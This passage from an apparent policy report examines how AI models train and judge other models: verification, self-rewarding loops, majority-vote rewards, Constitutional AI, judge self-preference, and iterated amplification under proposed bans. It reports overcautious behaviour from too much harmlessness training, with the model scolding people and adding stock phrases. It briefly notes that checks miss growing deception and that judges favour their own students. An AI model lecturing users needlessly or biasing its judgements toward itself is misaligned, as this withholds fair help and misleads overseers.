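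A check can be much less accurate and still help when there are many ways to be wrong, because the mistakes don't all push the student towards the same answer. In the eigenvalue task, a student trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the network that wrote them. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. Students matched the original network at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a check that accepts every right answer and 54% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers would then be right.

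Feng and colleagues also tested selection on news summaries. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on an eighth of the human-written summaries and had it summarise all the articles. They then trained students on the synthetic summaries most similar to the human ones. Even a student trained on only the best eighth of the synthetic summaries did better than one trained on every human summary. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues and one other study as evidence that verified data can sometimes beat the full human dataset. In the summary experiment, though, the check still needed the human summary of every article.

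When a model did the selecting, a Llama 3 model that wrote better summaries than Llama 2 selected hardly better than chance. Llama 2, however, selected from its own summaries well enough to produce a student better than itself. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured articles that were easy to learn from, and many of these were new to it. Outside information can therefore enter through the questions or articles even when a model makes every judgement.

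A biased check becomes a bigger problem over many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that the student moves towards the checker's own estimate. If each round removes a fifth of the distance between them, 11% remains after ten rounds. At first, filtering removes random errors, so the student improves even if the checker is slightly wrong. Later the checker's bias dominates, and the gains level off or reverse. Making such a checker stricter speeds up this convergence but doesn't change where the student ends up.

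They saw similar behaviour in a model that generates images of handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images, and a separate filter model selected the most realistic 10% of its output for the next round. With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached a score of 21.17 (lower is better) after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Filters trained on fewer images led to smaller gains, an early plateau or a decline.

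The filter is a model, but it learned about handwriting from real images. Similarly, the model that picked among Phi-1.5's answers had learned from an answer key. A source test based only on whether a model made the judgement would miss this. The test would have to cover where the model learned its standards, which could mean tracing the training data of every judge as well as every teacher.

### When a model can judge its own work

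A model can also improve by selecting from its own output if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the selected answers − accuracy of all answers

In the earlier example, the gap is 49 points for the accurate check, 9 for the weak judge and zero for the judge that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training on the selected answers can turn the gap into a lasting improvement, minus whatever the student fails to learn from them.

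Song and colleagues had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH and then grade those answers. For the smallest models, and for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every grading method. For medium and large models, the gap was positive when they wrote out their reasoning before grading. Asking them only how likely an answer was to be correct worked less reliably.

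With some grading methods, the gap also grew with pretraining computation when measured as a share of the possible improvement. (The weak judge's 9 points are 13% of the 70 points available.) When different models wrote and graded the answers, a better grader widened the gap and a better writer narrowed it.

The gains stopped after a handful of rounds, when the gap fell to zero whatever the model's size, and the answers became less varied. Most models failed to improve on tasks that depend on retrieving facts, probably because a model that lacks a fact can't recognise the right answer either. These were 2024 models, and larger ones may judge better, but the study gives no reason to think that size alone would prevent the gains from stopping.

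*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains such gains as sharpening, which makes a model more likely to give the answers it is already most confident in. A model can contain knowledge that it rarely expresses because finding the best answer takes too much computation. Training does that search in advance, so the model can later give the answer with less computation.

For example, a model may struggle to find two factors of 8,633 but easily check that 89 × 97 gives the right product. If it trains on guesses that pass its own check, it may get better at factoring without an outside one. Checking with a calculator would give the same results, but a source test would classify the two training runs differently. Sharpening also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide. In the eigenvalue task it wasn't, so the network couldn't pick out the better answers it had produced.

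### Majority votes as rewards

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) describes a way to train a model on questions that have no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that match it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the majority answer was more accurate than a typical single answer on three test sets, so a model can learn something from its own majority answers.

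But the reward is only as accurate as the vote, and voting reinforces errors the model makes often, as it did for the student that always gave its teacher's most common answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, the majority of 15 votes is right only 21% of the time. Training will then usually push the model towards the wrong answer, unless practice on other questions helps with this one.

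Later papers report this failure in practice. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer that earned rewards and gained votes from one round to the next. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer is not always the most common one, especially on complex problems, and that a vote discards all minority answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the size of the leading answer's majority and how often the lead changes. Neither measure requires an answer key, but a large, stable majority can still be wrong.

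Two of the proposed improvements bring in outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a tool to check the most popular answer. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained a Qwen model on relevant tasks from an existing collection before using majority votes. This combination gave the paper's best results on every mathematics benchmark.

A ban that used the source test to exempt training with outside checks would exempt the training most likely to push capabilities forward. Training that relies only on a model's judgement has tended to stall or entrench mistakes, while AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero made much larger gains with outside checks. The exemption makes more sense if the main concern is that faults will pass from one model to the next, because an outside check can catch a fault that all the models share. But it can catch only the faults it tests for, and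 a program that checks final answers won't detect whether the model is becoming more deceptive.

### Checks that models write

Checking a program by running it can still depend on a model's judgement if a model wrote the tests. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 40% of incorrect ones. If 30% of a student's programs are correct, only 52% of the programs that pass will be correct. A proof checker has a similar weakness when a model translates the problem into formal language. The checker can confirm that the proof is valid but not that the model translated the problem correctly.

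| Training | What gives the verdict | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | People |
| Absolute Zero | A program run | The programming language, though a model wrote the program |
| Handwritten digits | A trained filter | Real images |
| Physics problems | A program run | A model's reference solution |
| TTRL | A count of the votes | The model that is learning |

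For the easier problems in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the question, the solution, a reference program and the test inputs. The student model turned its solution into a program. A computer ran both programs and accepted the student's answer if the outputs matched to within a millionth. The comparison is purely mechanical, but it measures the student's agreement with Gemini.

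The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Reinforcement learning on the easy problems raised its score on new ones from 39.4% to 54.1%. It also gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of human-written problems, which suggests that it learned some physics and not just patterns specific to Gemini.

Woodward and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the student on another model's solutions that had passed the same tests. This copy scored higher on new easy problems, at 58.4%, but gained only 1.3 and 0.4 points on the human-written sets. A source test based only on the check would treat the two runs alike, even though the student was trained on its own solutions in one and on another model's in the other.

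The model-written material had some flaws. In early development, under 5% of Gemini's problems were ambiguous or had a wrong solution. Other problems came with notes on notation that revealed too much of the method, and correcting those notes lowered the trained student's score from about 60% to 54%. Woodward and colleagues found that grader failures affected at most 0.065% of attempts, but that figure covers programs that failed to run properly, not wrong reference answers, which would produce verdicts that look ordinary.

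### Whether the teacher's ability is a ceiling

Woodward and colleagues argue that because a frontier model wrote the problems, its physics ability limits what a student model can learn from them. Their filter largely imposes this limit, because they kept a problem only if OpenAI's GPT-5 could solve it. This removed 244 of the 1,350 easy problems that had passed the earlier quality checks. Some of the removed problems probably had wrong solutions, but others may have been correct and too hard for GPT-5. The experiment doesn't test the limit, since the student still failed nearly half of the easy problems that GPT-5 had solved.

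Even with this filter, the limit isn't strict. GPT-5 had three attempts at each hard problem and needed to succeed only once, so a problem it solves a third of the time would pass with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A student that learned to solve such problems every time would be more reliable than GPT-5, although these would still be problems GPT-5 can sometimes solve.

The argument fails when someone can check an answer without already knowing it, because the teacher's ability to solve problems then no longer limits what the student can learn. A model can multiply two large primes, give a student the product to factor, and check the answer by multiplication, even if the model couldn't factor the product alone. Absolute Zero works in a similar way, since running a program gives the right output even when the model that wrote the program couldn't predict it.

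The teacher still limits which problems the student practises on. It may never set problems on an important topic, and factoring practice won't teach a student physics. In much of theoretical physics, checking a derivation means comparing it with a trusted solution, so a limit like the one Woodward and colleagues describe is more plausible there than in factoring or programming.

A regulator could separate these cases by asking whether the check can detect the teacher's mistakes. Multiplication exposes false factors no matter who proposed them. During training, the physics tests count any answer that disagrees with Gemini's reference program as wrong, so they can't detect mistakes in that program. For a source test, they are therefore closer to a model's judgement, even though a computer does the checking.

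## Models as graders and sources of preference labels

A program can check a physics answer against a reference, but it can't check whether a refusal is polite. To train for qualities like politeness, developers need judgments, which they used to collect mainly from people and now often get from models.

### Turning preferences into training

In preference training, a labeller picks the better of two answers from the student, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts the labeller's choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

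P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are 2 and 1, it gives answer 1 a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the labeller picked answer 1 and 1.31 if the labeller picked answer 2.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student to maximise

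average reward − β · KL(student, starting model)

The second term penalises the student for moving away from the model it started as, because the reward model was mostly trained on answers like that model's and may score very different ones wrongly. The ideal student under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If the two answers above start out equally likely, the better one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other with β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. The student is hard to train towards answers that the starting model almost never writes, because those answers rarely turn up to be compared.

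Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it replaces the score r with β · log(p/p₀), where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the student and the starting model assign to the answer. A ban that mentioned only reward models would not cover DPO.

Even when people supply every label, a model supplies the reward during reinforcement learning. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, note that training on human feedback was therefore already a step towards AI supervision. A strict act test would cover ordinary training on human feedback unless the drafters exempted it.

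A model can replace the human labeller without changing the rest of the procedure, and each label may carry more information. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked a model which of two responses was better, "1" or "2", and recorded the probability of each answer, so a label could be 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a single choice. Models also tend to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

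### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to make a helpful assistant harmless without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained on human preferences for helpfulness alone, and wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

In the critique stage, the helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. In one example, the model was asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi and recommended an app. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against doing it. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions along with ordinary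 helpful answers. Models also wrote about three quarters of the prompts.

The largest model, with 52 billion weights, revised about as well without a critique as with one, and its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Critiques helped smaller models more.

In the labelling stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 labels, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness to train a single reward model. Models therefore supplied all the labels about harm, which made up about 57% of the total.

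Crowd workers found the final model more harmless than models trained entirely on human labels. But the comparison somewhat favours AI feedback. The researchers told these workers to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The human labels came from an earlier period, when the instructions probably rewarded evasion. Part of the difference may therefore come from better instructions rather than the change of labeller.

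Too much training made the model scold people and add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The labelling model became overconfident when it wrote out its reasoning first, and limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

### When the labeller is no stronger than the student

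Lee and colleagues directly compared human and AI labels under equal conditions, which Constitutional AI had not done. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, with the smallest as the student and the largest as the labeller. They trained one copy of the student on AI labels and another on human labels, and people then judged the answers.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the student before reinforcement learning | 71% | 63% |
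| Human labels against the student before reinforcement learning | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Labels from a model of the student's size, against the student before reinforcement learning | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scores from a model of the student's size, against the student before reinforcement learning | 74% | 66% |

The figures are the share of comparisons won by the option named first. None of the differences between human and AI labels in the table is statistically significant. In a separate harmlessness test, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either. Training on both human and AI labels did no better than training on human labels alone.

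In the runs with direct scores, the labeller rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, the labeller was the same model the student started from. After training, the student won 66% of comparisons with that starting model, although it had not learned from a stronger model.

The small labeller matched the human choice on 62.7% of pairs of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the largest labeller. Yet the student it trained won 68% of comparisons with the starting model, not significantly fewer than the 71% won by the largest labeller's student. This may be because a reward model trained on many labels averages out random mistakes, though it would not average out a consistent preference for, say, longer summaries. The trained students wrote longer answers, but they still beat the starting model after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

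### Self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model over several rounds, using the model itself to grade its answers. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times, out of 5. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest.

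| | Round 1 (before self-grading) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4's marks for maths, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model got better at writing answers that GPT-4 rated highly. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. But the answers more than doubled in length, and they acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. GPT-4 gave the model slightly higher marks for maths and reasoning, while the model's score on GSM8K, which has an answer key, fell. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a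 model use its existing knowledge.

The judge's improvement matters more for anyone worried about a loop, since a better judge could train a better student, which would then be a better judge. The evidence for it is thin so far, because agreement with human rankings rose by only 3 points over two rounds on a small test, which could be chance. Agreement had already risen by almost 14 points when the researchers first added the grading examples, but they had used human rankings to select those examples, keeping only the model-written evaluations that put the answers in the same order as people had.

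Despite its name, the loop also relied on other models. A fixed chat model from Meta wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the student to decide when to stop training. The experiment ended after three rounds, and Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off in realistic settings.

Some later work uses a much simpler judge. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Training on this reward is a form of the sharpening described earlier. The paper cites experiments in which this reward did better on reasoning than elaborate trained reward models.

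### Copying the judge instead

A gain from AI feedback doesn't show that the feedback was necessary. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular recipes fine-tuned a student on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 to judge the student's answers. They suspected that GPT-4's feedback was making up for the weakness of GPT-3.5 as a teacher.

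The researchers first reproduced the usual result: students fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers often gained more than 10 percentage points in win rate from further training on GPT-4's preferences. They then fine-tuned students only on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, and these students did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The same pattern appeared with Claude in place of GPT-4.

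A simple simulation with 100 possible answers shows why. The teacher's answers were typically better than about 80% of them, and the student's were better than about 40%. Training on preferences between the student's own answers moved the student towards the better ones, but few of those were as good as the teacher's, so copying the teacher worked better.

Given this finding, much of the small student's gain in the Google experiment could be capability transferred from the large model through its labels. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the student would have done just as well by copying the large model's summaries. But capability transfer can't explain the gain in the run where the student's own starting model provided the labels, because the student would have learned nothing from copying itself.

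The Sharma experiment has a weakness too. GPT-4 judged the final test, and later research found that judges favour students trained on text the judge wrote, so some of the advantage of copying GPT-4 may be a matter of style. The result also depends on the student. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's preferences than other models did. Training it on preferences between a stronger model's answers raised its win rate only from 45.0% to 47.6%, which suggests that the model itself was the main limit.

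*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) studies a weak model that learns from some labelled pairs and then labels a much larger set. The paper argues that the most capable models don't necessarily give much better feedback for this kind of work. If so, a rule that covered only judges stronger than the student would miss a useful form of AI feedback, even if copying a strong model often works better when one is available.

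### Biases in the judges

Models acting as judges can prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) separates this self-preference from self-recognition, since a model can favour its own text without being able to identify it. Some self-preference is legitimate because a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that this explains much of the preference in capable models. Harmful self-preference remains, especially on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. Stronger models get fewer questions wrong, but when they do, they favour their own wrong answers more. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduces the problem.

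The same bias can extend to a model's students. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers averaged the two win rates given to a student and calculated the percentage by which its teacher's rate exceeded that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges.

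| Pair of judges | Mistral student (7 billion weights) | Qwen student (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 don't prove that those judges were fair to each other's students, because the measure compares two judges and can't detect a bias they share. Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew with the proportion of synthetic text in the training data and was worst for the smallest students. Leakage can arise when the judge and the teacher are the same model, when one derives from the other, or when both belong to the same family.

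This leakage can directly distort an outcome test. Phi-4 almost tied with its teacher, GPT-4o, on ArenaHard, which uses a judge model. Li and colleagues point out that developers commonly use GPT-4 models both to write training data and to judge such tests. If phi-4's judge was related to its teacher, leakage could partly explain the near tie. Evaluators should use unrelated judges, but can do so only if they know which models were used to train the student.

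Correcting a judge's bias is harder than finding it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that subtracting the effect of length, to correct a preference for long answers, made rankings worse on a set of news summaries. People also rated the longer summaries in that set more highly. The share of the best summaries that the judge found fell from 0.52 to 0.43. Verdicts also vary by chance, and GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1.

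A judge's preferences also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores for single answers with direct choices between two answers, and found that the two methods disagreed in 60% of comparisons for both people and models. A developer who switches from choices to scores may therefore train a different student with the same judge. Yet *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems treat the judge's output as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

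### How much labelling a judge can save

Evaluators could use a small number of trusted labels to correct a large number of cheap verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and verdicts are free, the number of trusted labels needed falls from n to

n · (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then ρ is about 0.51, and a measurement needs about 735 trusted labels instead of 1,000.

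Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using it can't reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however the evaluators correct its verdicts. A teacher is therefore a poor choice for testing whether its student has surpassed it, because its verdicts are least useful when the student is better. The result is about measuring a model and doesn't limit what a student can learn from a judge.

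### Rubrics and current practice

Developers nonetheless now routinely use model judges in training. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how they adopted the judges' verdicts for reward models, synthetic data filtering and post-training more generally. The paper focuses on judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict, which makes them more like external verifiers.

As Lambert explains, rubrics extend reinforcement learning to subjects without checkable answers. A rubric for the crayon problem might give 5 points for the right number, 3 for valid steps and 2 for wording a child could follow. If a judge finds that an answer meets only the first and last criteria, the reward is 7 out of 10. The judge makes several narrow decisions instead of a single broad one, and a person can see which criteria the answer met.

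The wording of the criteria can matter as much as the judge. Yuan and colleagues gave the same model two grading prompts. The first told it to add a point for each quality the answer had, and the second told it to choose among five descriptions of overall quality. Agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with the first prompt and 26.6% with the second. People wrote both prompts, so in this case human wording affected agreement far more than two rounds of self-training did.

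Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, combined rubrics with self-grading. The model compared its own answers in pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot also kept training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping this would improve its judgement of writing and conversation too. This design is hard to classify with a source test, because the model judges the essays itself but part of its training as a judge comes from outside checks.

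Developers can easily leave a judge model out of their disclosures. A judge leaves only scores, whereas a teacher model's text stays in the training data, where an outsider might recognise its style. Anthropic could accuse DeepSeek of using Claude as a reward model because the requests went through Anthropic's own service. A company that grades with its own unreleased model leaves no such trace, so a disclosure rule would have to explicitly require developers to disclose their judges and the rubrics they use.

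### Whether AI feedback counts as improvement

One argument for exempting AI feedback is that the judge only applies standards that people wrote. Constitutional AI fits this fairly well. Anyone can read its 16 principles in a few minutes, but nobody could make sense of tens of thousands of private human labels. Bai and colleagues presented this as a gain in transparency, and a regulator can also inspect the principles.

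A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" doesn't settle most cases. The labelling model had to interpret the principles 182,831 times, and its interpretations decided which behaviour training reinforced. One unintended result was a model that told people they were valued when they asked about terrorism. Bai and colleagues warn that supervision by AI further automates decisions and may obscure them.

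The argument for an exemption is also weaker when the standard is a skill. When asked which answer is more helpful, a judge that can spot the better program or the sounder plan will reinforce ability as well as manners. There is still limited evidence that this raises capability much. The self-rewarding model got no better at school mathematics, and copying a strong judge's answers often worked as well as learning from its preferences. These results are from 2023 and 2024, though, and judges have become far more capable since.

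A broad ban meant to make AI safer would forbid one method of training models to be harmless. *Constitutional AI* describes this method as "self-improvement", and a model trains another model throughout, so it would fail an act test. Developers could go back to human labels, but people would then have to read the harmful answers, and each change of policy would require a new round of labelling, making this kind of safety training slower and more expensive.

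An exemption for safety training would have to depend on the criteria given to the judge model, because the same method works for almost any goal. A developer could keep the same software and replace "less harmful" with "more likely to get past the network's defences". The exemption would also have to require tests of the finished model, to catch training that had improved something else.

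## Iterated amplification and distillation under a ban

Some safety researchers try to train student models that surpass their teachers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to do or judge, such as setting economic policy. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the next model learns to give the combined answer directly.

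Ajeya Cotra's post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents the idea as a way around a trade-off between safety and capability. A model that only imitates people is fairly safe, because it stays within the range of known human behaviour, but it can do little that people can't. A model rewarded for results can discover better methods, but the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a capable model may earn it in ways they would hate. Iterated amplification is meant to reach high capability through many small steps of imitation, each directed by a person, so that the model stays aligned with that person's interests while it becomes far more capable than any human.

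### One question through two rounds

The person who directs the process is called the overseer. The loop has four steps:

1. The overseer takes a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The overseer combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give that answer directly, and the loop starts again with the improved model.

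The first three steps are amplification, because the overseer and the copies together can do more than one copy alone. The last is distillation. If H is the overseer and Aₜ is the model after round t, then

Aₜ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₜ))

AlphaGo Zero follows the same pattern as iterated amplification, with tree search in place of the overseer. Go's rules determine who won, but in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer is how the overseer splits questions and combines answers.

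One of the 2018 tasks amounts to tracking a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose a machine shuffles the same way every time, moving the card in slot 1 to slot 3, slot 3 to slot 4, slot 4 to slot 7, and slot 7 to slot 2. The model has to work out where the card that starts in slot 1 ends up after four shuffles. The overseer can look up the effect of a single shuffle, and the model starts out answering at random.

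In round one, the overseer answers two-shuffle questions without help. The card goes from slot 1 to 3 and then to 4, so the answer is 4. The developer trains the model on many such answers until it can answer two-shuffle questions without looking up each shuffle.

In round two, the overseer takes the four-shuffle question and asks the model where a card from slot 1 is after two shuffles. The model answers 4. The overseer then asks where a card from slot 4 is after two shuffles, and the model answers 2. The answer to the four-shuffle question is therefore 2, and the model now learns to give it directly.

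Each round doubles the number of shuffles the model can handle. If the overseer consults the model twice per question, the model after n rounds stands in for a team of 2ⁿ − 1 overseers. The team would have 3 overseers after two rounds, 31 after five and more than a million after twenty, but each round needs only one overseer and the latest model.

### What the experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues trained small models on five tasks of this kind. No people took part, because a handwritten algorithm did the splitting.

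| Task | What the model had to answer | Calls to the splitting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item is after up to 63 shuffles | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
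| Wildcard search | The total of all entries that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The baseline was ordinary training on the correct answers. The amplified runs did not use those answers, though the splitting algorithm could look up single facts, such as the effect of one shuffle. The models in these runs still learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question.

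Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, far more than the number of calls to the splitting algorithm. Christiano and colleagues kept the calls down by training a second model to imitate the algorithm and using it to produce the training data. At five minutes per call, a person could do the splitting for the most demanding task in about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more calls. Because the second model produces the training data, no person would have looked at most of it, even with a human overseer.

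The researchers acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can break interesting real-world questions into smaller ones. The tasks also involve no values, so they can't show whether a model would keep its overseer's values through many rounds.

Later work with language models has tested parts of the design. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes its method as an instance of iterated amplification. A model summarises short passages of a book, then summarises the summaries, until one remains. The method fixes in advance how the text is split, and training starts with the short passages instead of using the whole tree of summaries. A person can judge a higher-level summary against the shorter ones beneath it without reading the whole book.

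*LADDER* (2025) uses a similar loop without human supervision. A model writes easier versions of a problem it can't solve, then easier versions of those, until it reaches problems it can handle. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with its answers checked numerically. This raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 2% to 82% on undergraduate integration problems. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) objects that nothing guarantees the "easier" problems have the intended mathematical relationship to the original. In iterated amplification, the overseer is supposed to check this.

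### How the rules would apply

An act test would forbid iterated amplification outright, because it trains one model on another model's answers. ControlAI's condition would probably forbid it too, since a model that answers all the subquestions has a major role.

As with expert iteration, the result of an outcome test depends on what counts as the teacher. Each new model is meant to surpass the previous one, but in the 2018 experiments the model was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. A developer who counted that system as the teacher could therefore claim that no student ever beat its teacher, even if twenty rounds had turned a useless model into one more capable than any person.

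A rule based on human approval suits the design better. The IDAIS-Beijing red line lets AI systems improve other AI systems if people explicitly approve and assist, and an overseer who splits the questions is assisting. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the overseer examines the model whenever it changes, which would come close to satisfying an approval rule. But the overseer does this with the model's help, so the approval depends partly on the model being examined.

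Such a rule also needs to define a round. Cotra describes a series of finished models, each helping to train the next, so a person could approve each one before it is used. But in the 2018 experiments, splitting, answering and training ran in parallel, and the model changed continuously. Still, the researchers made the tasks harder whenever the model reached 85% accuracy, and a regulator could require approval at points like those.

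The overseer's role may also shrink over time. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a very sophisticated model might eventually choose the subquestions itself. The British draft bill might still not apply if a person had approved this arrangement before each material stage, even though a model would decide how to break up every problem.

### Whether hard questions can be split up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a long critique of the approach, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined workers who each exist for a single day, know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He could not see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. He argued that if no worker understands the method, they are merely operating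 a machine that does. He compared them to the person in John Searle's thought experiment who produces Chinese sentences by following rules, without knowing any Chinese.

Christiano had raised a similar difficulty when he wondered how people who had never encountered calculus, working for one day each, could write a good textbook on general relativity. He replied to Yudkowsky that they disagreed about whether thinking can be divided up. He proposed finding simple tasks on which their predictions differed and running the experiment.

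The 2018 paper argues that splitting a task among copies of the model doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the overseer could ask separately about costs, usefulness and risks, split each of those questions again, and then decide how much each consideration matters. This is plausible for transit planning, since human organisations already divide the work in much the same way, but less convincing when the hard part is a new concept that somebody has to understand as a whole.

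*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes another way to supervise tasks that are hard to split up. Experts in different fields each rule out answers they know to be wrong.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the loop could keep improving without an outside measure of success. AlphaGo Zero could correct its mistakes using the results of finished games, but an amplified system can only check itself against the opinions it eventually settles on. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way.

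### Whether faults build up

Small errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose each round of training copies the overseer's combined answers with 99% accuracy, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A 32-shuffle answer depends on 31 copied steps, so the model gets it right 0.99³¹ ≈ 73% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it is right 97% of the time.

The 2018 experiments show a mild version of this effect. At each level of difficulty, the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers. The models learned the tasks anyway, probably because training continued at every level, so improvements on easy questions carried over to harder ones. The splitting algorithm also declined to answer when the subanswers were inconsistent, and a human overseer could do the same.

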